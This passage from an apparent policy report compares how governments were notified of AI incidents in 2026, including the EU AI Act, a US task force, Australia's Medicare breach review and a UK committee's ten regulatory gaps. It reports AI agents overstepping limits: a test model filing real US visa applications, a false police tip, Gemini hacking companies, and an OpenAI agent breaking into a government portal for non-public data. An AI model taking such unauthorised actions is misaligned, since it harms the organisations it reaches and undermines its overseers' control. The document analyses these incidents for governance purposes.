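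Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, anyone in the EU can request an alert or incident report, even if the AI Act does not oblige officials to publish it. The Commission must justify a refusal, but it could often do so by citing the need to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests. The person would also need to know or suspect that the document existed. In the wiki case, the Commission did not confirm that the document existed until journalists had exposed the incident.

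Foreign governments may eventually learn more about AI incidents than the European public does. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with authorities in other countries that have agreed to protect it. An American or British regulator could learn this way about an incident that its own law did not require anyone to report.

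## Notice without a statute: the United States and Australia in 2026

Neither the US federal government nor Australia has a reporting law like those in California and the EU. In 2026 companies still told both governments about AI agents that had misused official websites, and told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography. The companies chose when and where to send these notices and what to include.

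### Anthropic's visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had applied for US visas. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and nineteen in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The department had not processed any of them and said its systems were never compromised.

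Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government, along with other unintended actions by its models. In July, for example, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule that companies must promptly report what they find would have shortened the delay by only days, while better monitoring of the tests might have shortened it by weeks.

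Google was slower to disclose a more serious incident, in which its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

President Trump announced a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Scott Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering.

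Within a week, the visa applications prompted the task force's first action. The task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and to cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). Its leaders also warned that late notice and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

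Despite this wording, the demand appears to have no legal force of its own. The task force threatened no specific penalty. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Some AI chief executives had signed an accord with Trump in September committing their companies to controls and audits, but Trump described it only as "morally binding".

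The administration is relying on lawsuits to make companies careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. Under the main federal hacking statute, a prosecutor must prove that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. If an agent broke in by itself, perhaps nobody at the company intended the break-in. Liability is also a poor way to enforce reporting, because victims can't sue if they never learn whose agent caused the damage.

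The government still has informal leverage. It buys a lot of AI, Ferguson's agency can sue companies that deceive consumers, and few executives would want a public quarrel with the director of national intelligence. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. A developer would probably comply after an obvious breach, but might not if the incident was ambiguous and outsiders were unlikely to discover it.

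### What developers could report, and to whom, by December

The task force assigned Michael to design a process for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards) and other problems. He was still discussing reporting protocols with AI companies in mid-November, and the process was apparently unfinished in early December.

Three agencies had meanwhile produced something more detailed. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test advanced agents. Hoefer describes two definitions in them:

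- A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator set up. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.
- A *control near miss* falls short of that, but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

An event does not count as a control incident if its main cause was an attacker who gave the agent malicious instructions.

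The visa applications look like control incidents under this definition. So does the Hugging Face breach, which California officials thought fell below their state's threshold. American developers must therefore follow California's narrow definition, while the broader federal one is voluntary.

The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, and find the root cause. They then want developers to write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. An official who received all this would know far more than one who received only the four pieces of information California requires. But the agencies cannot require it, and Hoefer mentions no duty for the agencies to reply to a report or to tell Congress when a series of reports reveals a gap in the law.

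Because the administration relies on lawsuits, companies also have a reason to leave out what failed and when engineers knew about it. Hoefer expects a plaintiff or prosecutor to want those details.

The task force seems to have recognised this. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, was close to expiring. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes advice to federal agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that volunteer reports. Emergent is a software vendor and gets the date of the meeting wrong, so its account needs better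 confirmation. If it is right, the task force moved from threats to incentives in about a month without making a rule. Limiting regulatory liability would not stop private lawsuits, however.

The government may examine the gaps more thoroughly later. When the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, it began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how government should handle advanced AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The advisers will evaluate risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". They could tell the President which of these risks no agency can control, but he would not have to act on their findings.

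### The cryptography findings

OpenAI and Anthropic also told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and software updates secure. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

This warning was closer to a notification than the report about the visa forms was, because it concerned a continuing danger that no regulator fully controls. The government can replace a weak cryptographic standard, but no regulator decides which mathematical problems an AI company may give its models.

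In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

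There is a reasonable case for one. Replacing a widely used form of cryptography can take years because manufacturers build it into so many devices. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and decode them once they learn how, so even a prompt replacement would not protect messages they have already recorded. Each new finding, and each person who knows about it, makes an early leak more likely.

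Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause at two American companies would not stop others from finding the same weaknesses. It could also deprive defenders of research they need to design and test replacements.

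A pause gives users time to change their systems if rivals are many years from making the same discoveries, but users may have less warning before the first attack if rivals are only months away. The companies have tried to avoid the choice by restricting access without announcing a pause, but this works only if their security is good enough to protect the findings.

The NSA is also an awkward organisation to rely on alone. It protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may benefit from a weakness that the public needs fixed. A company that finds such a weakness should also tell NIST, which sets federal cryptographic standards and does not collect intelligence.

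Officials could publish much of a notice like this without helping attackers, if they released its parts at different times.

| Part of the notice | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence, date and recipients | Soon, in general terms | Legislators can ask what the government did |
| What the government requested and what the company agreed to | Soon | It gives attackers very little help |
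| Which systems are affected | When users have a safer alternative | A name tells attackers where to look |
| Evidence about how urgent the danger is | To trusted outside experts at once, to the public later | Somebody independent should check the companies' judgement |
| The method of attack | After most users have switched | Researchers need it to avoid repeating the mistake |

Even the first row carries some risk, because someone who knows that a weakness exists has more reason to spend money looking for it, especially if AI can do most of the work. But the attempt to keep the whole exchange secret failed anyway when a newspaper reported the NSA's request. A short official statement could have given Congress the same information earlier and more reliably.

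### Who knew about the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes data on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and had not given it the safeguards typical of its public models. The agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials.

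Outsiders can follow what happened next almost hour by hour because the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. The dates up to 19 September come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
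| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI; the email goes unnoticed |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | The agency's security chief alerts other technology executives | Senior staff in one agency |
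| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | The same agency |
| About 19 September | News reaches the rest of government | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises OpenAI | The public |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it, in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company then waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia, and the government took another nine to pass the message on.

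In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. It admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. It later told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

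OpenAI was also partly at fault for the nine-day delay inside government. It sent its email to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, although the agency's security operations centre works around the clock. The email was about a "security vulnerability" in the portal, so staff investigated whether the vulnerability was real, which is a sensible response to an ordinary tip. But ministers also needed to know that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to.

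The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), reached a similar conclusion. It called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious cyberattacks but did not help staff recognise a new kind of incident. Because nobody was sure how new this incident was, officials across government did not consider its policy implications early on.

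The government also struggled to give the public an accurate account. On 24 September, Albanese said the breach happened on 18 July, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The date in the documents is a month earlier, and OpenAI also says the breach happened in June. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

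### Whether Australian law required earlier notice

Australian law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The country's privacy law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of personal information that it holds, but OpenAI did not hold Medicare's data and had found no sign that its agent took personal information. The law on critical infrastructure requires operators to report attacks on their own systems. Both laws place the duty to report on the victim, which in this case did not know what had happened.

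A reporting deadline for AI developers would have helped somewhat. Under California's 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have heard almost four weeks earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and neither state's definition of an incident would clearly have covered it.

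### What Australia has proposed

Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. Only the recommendations were public at first, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), but PM&C has since published the findings too.

In accepting the third recommendation, the Australian government agreed only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. It could still decide against such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no date for one.

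Ministers plan to go further by creating an AI safety regulator (The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026)) and introducing "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Dedicated AI safety legislation could follow in 2027. Until Parliament passes it, an AI developer that discovers a similar breach will have no more legal duty to report it than OpenAI had in August.

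The Australian government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Such an offence could avoid the intent requirement that weakens American hacking law. Depending on how Parliament drafted it, prosecutors might only have to prove that the company took too few precautions, not that anyone intended the agent to break in.

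The review also recommends closer ties with developers. Officials would work with a taskforce that OpenAI has set up for Australia, explore staff exchanges, and encourage AI companies to do research and training in the country. The reviewers expect these ties to increase the government's leverage, but the ties could also reduce it if ministers become reluctant to punish a company whose investment they want. This is a good reason to keep the new regulator separate from the officials trying to attract AI companies.

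### Relying on companies' goodwill

Informal notice lets a company report something that no legislator anticipated, such as a model that files visa forms or finds flaws in cryptography, without first checking whether it meets a legal definition. It also lets governments adapt quickly. The three American agencies published their practices twelve days after Trump announced the task force, and Australia completed a review and accepted its recommendations in under eight weeks. Few legislatures could have passed a law in either period. British MPs, by contrast, had been asking for a review of gaps in AI regulation since August 2023.

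Australia responded quickly partly because the victim was the government. An agent had broken into a government website, and the Prime Minister had publicly criticised the company. A similar breach at a small business might not have led to any review. Services Australia helped conduct Australia's review, although its own handling of the email was among the problems.

Informal notice is not reliably fast either. In July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about its agents' role within about two days of discovering it, but it waited at least four weeks to report the Medicare breach. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, whereas Services Australia had not noticed the breach. A company may feel least pressure to report an incident when nobody else knows about it.

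The American response may have discouraged disclosure. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and the task force responded with a public warning to the whole industry. Another developer could conclude that saying nothing would have been safer. A company's willingness to disclose can also change with its circumstances. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, so it will have public shareholders to consider when it decides how to announce bad news.

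Without a public record, people cannot tell whether a developer that has announced nothing told officials privately. Australians know how long each stage of the Medicare notice took because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released them. In the United States, nobody outside the companies and the government can yet work out a similar timeline for the visa applications or the cryptography findings.

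## British MPs' ten gaps and the government's measures, autumn 2026

Britain also relied on companies' cooperation in 2026, as its AI Security Institute tested frontier models before release only if developers agreed. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, in which MPs listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. No law requires a parliamentary committee to notify ministers of risks that existing regulation does not cover, but this one did part of the work that the government had promised in its 2024 review of regulators' powers.

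### How a select committee gives notice

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of a government department. Seven of this committee's eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, are from the governing Labour Party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss its criticism as an opposition attack.

The committee's members choose what to investigate and when. They can warn ministers about a danger without first showing that no existing regulator has the power to deal with it, and without estimating the cost of a remedy.

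MPs began asking questions after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to incidents such as the Hugging Face breach and whether he thought those rules were adequate. She asked for a reply within two weeks and said she intended to publish it.

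Byrne wrote to the minister on 16 September, and Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A chair's letter can therefore get a public answer much faster than a full report, but the minister can answer without committing to anything.

The committee took evidence on 13 October, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. Few other arrangements make companies respond to their critics in public on the same day. However, a public hearing is unsuitable for discussing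 exactly how a model could help somebody build a weapon.

The members agreed their report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing. Under the usual two-month convention, ministers have until 18 January 2027 to reply publicly, and can reject every recommendation. The committee can then call them back for questioning or seek a debate in the Commons, but it cannot penalise them for refusing or replying late.

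### The ten gaps

The committee's members think frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage its risks. They note that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. They list ten gaps, which leave different dangers unaddressed.

1. *Acceptable harm.* Britain has not defined which harms from AI are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. Testers might find that a model helps a novice with part of a weapon's design, but they have no official threshold for deciding whether that should stop its release.
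2. *Access to models.* Officials have no statutory power to examine a model. A developer can refuse access, or grant it too late for the results to affect the release.
3. *Independent verification.* Nobody outside a company has to check its safety claims, so the public depends on what the company chooses to reveal. Byrne later complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to his transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).
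4. *Internal use, training and containment.* A model can do damage before its developer sells it to anyone, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Controls that begin at release come too late for this.
5. *Evidence before release.* A developer does not have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Officials who suspect a danger have to find the evidence themselves, often in a system they have had little time to study.
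6. *Incident reporting.* Developers have no general duty to tell the British government when a model escapes its controls. Officials may learn about it from the victim or a newspaper.
7. *The power to stop a model.* If the institute found a model too dangerous to release, it could not order the developer to hold it back. Members of the House of Lords had asked in September for emergency powers, such as an AI "kill switch", as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026).
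8. *Irreversible release.* A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.
9. *Liability and redress.* People may struggle to get compensation when AI harms them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent the harm.
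10. *Whistleblowers.* Employees may be the first to notice a danger, but they risk their careers if they report it without strong legal protection.

Seven of the ten gaps, from access to irreversible release, stem from the same remit gap. No British regulator is responsible for overseeing the development of frontier models. If Parliament gave a regulator that responsibility but no powers to inspect, investigate or stop a model, it would replace that gap with several powers gaps.

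Thresholds also limit incident reporting, because an AI agent can escape without causing anything that must be reported under Britain's existing rules on data breaches and cyber incidents.

The other three gaps are harder to classify. Ministers would have to decide how much harm is acceptable even if every regulator had ideal powers. Compensation and whistleblower protection depend largely on courts and employment tribunals, so Parliament could improve both without creating a regulator.

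None of the ten gaps is mainly about staffing or coordination, but the committee addresses both elsewhere. It wants the government to keep enough expertise to understand frontier models, and to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

The committee made recommendations on every gap and concluded that no single approach would be enough. Its members think five may be necessary:

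- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm would be the most useful of these against unforeseen dangers, because Parliament would not have to list them in advance. But developers would need to know how much prevention was enough, and to tell them, officials would first have to decide what harm was acceptable. British courts would also struggle to enforce the duty against a company with no staff or assets in the country, which is one reason to want a convention. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

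### What ministers announced on 12 October

The government announced its measures in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the day before the committee's hearing. In it, Narayan said Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their products, and he described work in five areas.

The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers and officials had spent several weeks in talks with the developers and the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to models. The talks succeeded, but they support the committee's concern about access, because an inspector with a statutory right of entry would not have needed them.

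Government cyber specialists had used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension. Unlike rules for developers, this work makes systems harder to attack whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all.

The remaining three areas were at an earlier stage. Officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report near misses. They also planned to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders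 verify developers' claims.

A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance and reporting to the Prime Minister leads the wider work. The package therefore had senior support, but most of the measures that might close the gaps the committee identified were still under consideration.

Narayan explained his thinking in a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued from this example that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The law also let the factory inspectors enter a mill without the owner's permission, and the AI Security Institute has no comparable power.

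### The bill's clause on AI companies

A week later the government proposed a legal power over AI developers. On 19 October it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill updates security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT.

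Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a new clause that would leave ministers largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company, examine its systems or make it run its own tests. They could impose sanctions on a company that did not comply.

The clause would apply to developers anywhere in the world. If a British energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come within the bill's scope. This could include the developer of an open-weight model, who may not know that the company has downloaded it. The approach resembles the Treasury's power to designate critical suppliers to banks, but covers more sectors.

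Parliament would settle many of the details later. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to consult industry and make secondary legislation before using the new powers. The government also proposed to share information only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This limit should reassure developers worried about their trade secrets, though an American company might still worry about what British officials would tell American officials.

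The bill was in its final stages by early December, but its text could still change. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### The case against the clause

Smith accepts that AI risks are real and that government should help to reduce them, but objects to how ministers introduced the clause. They tabled it at the last substantive stage for amendments in the Lords, and Smith expected a single day's debate to be the only real chance to examine it. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments a month later, but by then it was too late for a committee of MPs to go through the clause line by line. Leaving the details to secondary legislation adds to the problem, because Parliament can normally accept or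 reject such rules but not amend them.

Britain also has no developer of general-purpose models comparable to the leading American and Chinese companies. If those companies delay releases to avoid British inspections, British businesses will wait longer for tools that could help them find weaknesses before attackers do. Smith cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

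Those figures are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the clause would cause many delays. Britain reached 7% without a law on frontier AI, and the EU, with the AI Act and several other strict technology laws, was only four percentage points higher. The combined figure also does not distinguish between delays and losing access altogether, though a delay of a few weeks would do much less harm.

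The best defence of a broad clause is that nobody can predict which tests will be useful in two years. The committee's members also want regulation to become more flexible. But Parliament could let officials choose how to test a model while setting firmer limits on which developers they may inspect, what they may do with the results and how a company can appeal. The consultation is a chance to add some of these limits, though a later government could remove them more easily than limits in the Act.

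### Which gaps the measures would close

Another government amendment affects the power to stop a model. In August ministers proposed a power to ban technology suppliers from critical sectors on national security grounds, according to Martin's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (2026). A senior minister could, for example, order a hospital or power company to stop buying from a supplier or to disable a product it already used. Ministers would have to announce that they had issued an order and name the company that received it, but they would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy of the order.

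Even if the bill becomes law with all these powers, it will close none of the ten gaps completely.

| Gap | Measure proposed by early December 2026 | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable harm | None | Ministers' decision on thresholds |
| Access to models | Inspection and testing under the clause | Developers that supply no essential service |
| Independent verification | Official testing; early work on verification | A general duty to submit to outside checks |
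| Internal use and containment | Possible inspection of existing suppliers | Clear rules for unreleased models |
| Evidence before release | Power to require tests | A duty to show safety before every release |
| Incident reporting | Reports from organisations the bill covers; near misses under consideration | A clear duty on developers to report escapes |
| Power to stop a model | Orders to critical sectors to drop a supplier | Sale to everybody else |
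| Irreversible release | None | Checks before a developer publishes weights |
| Liability and redress | None | Clearer routes to compensation |
| Whistleblowers | None | Stronger legal protection |

The bill would do most about access and testing. Its main weakness is that it starts with essential services and extends to their suppliers. A new developer could train a very dangerous model without any customers in British energy or health. An established developer might already count as a supplier because of an older model, but the regulations would have to specify whether inspectors could also examine its unreleased models.

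Its reporting rules have a similar limit. Organisations would have to send an initial notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, would receive both. The rules would cover significant security breaches even if services kept running, which is better than waiting for visible disruption. But the victim of an attack may not know that an AI agent was responsible, and the agent's developer may have no duty to report it even if it knows.

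The bill does not yet cover government services. In late November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office promised another amendment to the bill, but it would only commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. If an agent broke into a British government website, as one did in Australia, the bill's reporting deadlines might not apply.

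### Whether the AI Security Institute could enforce the law

If ministers gain powers to inspect developers, the AI Security Institute has the most relevant expertise to use them, but it has always worked with companies' consent. Taylor, in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose and describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

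The main argument for giving the institute enforcement powers is that very few experts can test a frontier model well, and AI companies can pay them much more than a government can. A separate regulator would have to recruit from the same small group and would take time to learn what the institute already knows. Britain might have a weak regulator and a weakened institute for several years.

The argument against giving the institute enforcement powers is that they could damage the relationship with developers that makes it useful. Developers may show the institute's scientists an unreleased model partly because the scientists cannot fine them for what they find. If the scientists could, developers' lawyers might insist on supervising every conversation. The institute would also have a conflict of interest if it helped a developer improve a safeguard and later had to decide whether that safeguard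 was adequate. The American transport safety board is separate from the aviation regulator for much the same reason.

However, an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation has a reason not to offend a company over its current model, because it needs the company's permission to test the next one. The committee's members want to protect and strengthen this cooperation, but not to rely on it alone.

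A separate regulator could hold the power to demand access and issue orders, while the institute carried out the tests. This would resolve the conflict only if the law specified which findings the institute must pass on. If the institute had to report everything, companies would treat its scientists as inspectors, but if it needed permission to report anything, the regulator might not hear about a dangerous model. A reasonable compromise would let the institute keep routine findings confidential but require it to report a serious danger that the developer had failed to fix.

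Burnham is expanding the institute's work. He has offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations, and it will publish proposals for international standards. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money should add to the institute's capacity but does not give it the right to enter a laboratory.

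### The institute's warning and the government's reply

On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They stressed their uncertainty but warned that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the directors saw evidence that this was speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

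The institute's letter was close to a notification. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, and his office published it that afternoon. But the institute had no duty to write the letter, and Burnham had no duty to publish or answer it, so a Prime Minister who disliked the warning could have kept it private.

Burnham told the chairs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain some of the increase. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four principles for an international agreement. The principles are that people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent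 experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public good and be kept from malicious users.

Byrne said these principles echoed many of those in his committee's report. They support its case for incident reporting and independent verification, but Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation, not as commitments to change British law. He did not go through the ten gaps or say which recommendations the government accepted.

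The government had not published a formal reply to the committee by 5 December. If Parliament passes the cyber security bill before the reply is due in January, ministers will need to put any remaining recommendations they accept in another bill.

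## Comparing the cases, and a process for AI built from them

The table sets the main route in each case against the eight design choices.

| Case | Notifying body | Trigger | Addressee | Deadline for reply | Duty to respond | Publication | Confidentiality | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK central AI risk function | Officials, who may advise | None set | Ministers | None | None | None required | Register kept inside government | None required |
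| Bank of England's FPC | FPC, which may recommend | Its judgement, plus the Treasury's evidence test | Treasury | None | None | Within six weeks | FPC must review secrecy | FPC reviews its own requests |
| US safety boards | DNFSB and NTSB | The board's judgement | Energy or Transportation Secretary | 45 or 90 days | Reasons for any refusal | Notice and reply | DNFSB exempts classified material | The boards and Congress |
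| Coroners | Any coroner, who must report | Concern about future deaths | Anyone able to act | 56 days | Action or reasons | Notice and reply | Chief Coroner removes dangerous details | Names of those who do not reply |
| California's SB 53 | Developers, who must report | A defined incident | State emergency office | None | None | Yearly anonymised summary | Exempt from records requests | None for the definition |
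| EU expert alert | Scientific panel, which may alert | Reason to suspect an EU-wide risk | AI Office | Two weeks | A decision, without reasons | None stated | Members sign declarations | None stated |
| Informal notice in the US and Australia | Companies, if they choose | The company's judgement | Any agency | None | None | Up to those involved | Up to those involved | None required |
| UK select committee | MPs, who may report | MPs' judgement | Government | Two months, by convention | By convention only | Notice and reply | Works mostly in public | Hearings and debates |

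Coroners must give notice, and so must EU national authorities when they find that an AI system is dangerous even though it complies with the rules. Developers in California must report events, but not gaps in the law. The bodies best placed to see a gap across a whole economy or financial system, such as the FPC, the EU's scientific panel and Britain's central risk function, have a right to raise it but no duty to do so.

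In five of the eight cases, the government can lawfully stay silent, although British ministers answer select committees by convention. The EU's AI Office must make a decision but doesn't have to explain it. Only the American boards and the coroners have a legal right to reasons. Even from their cases, we can learn little about how a government would answer a request to create a regulator it had not planned. The closest example is the coroner's report on Molly Russell's death, which reached ministers when their bill was already in Parliament.

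This comparison makes secrecy harder to justify. The DNFSB deals with nuclear weapons plants and the FPC with dangers that could start a bank run, yet both normally publish their recommendations and hold back only what would do harm. Most of the AI arrangements withhold information by default.

Follow-up is the rarest element. The NTSB and the European Systemic Risk Board decide for themselves whether a recipient has done enough, but no AI arrangement in the table gives anyone that job. A body that checks on progress for years needs permanent staff and a budget, which a hostile government can cut. Coroners are much harder to silence because there are many of them, but each sees only a few deaths. One solution is to let many bodies give notice of risks and make a single body responsible for checking what happens next.

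### What 24 governments do about AI incidents

The eight cases come from only four jurisdictions. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 governance index covers 24 countries, using public information available up to 31 August. It places each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and counts the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

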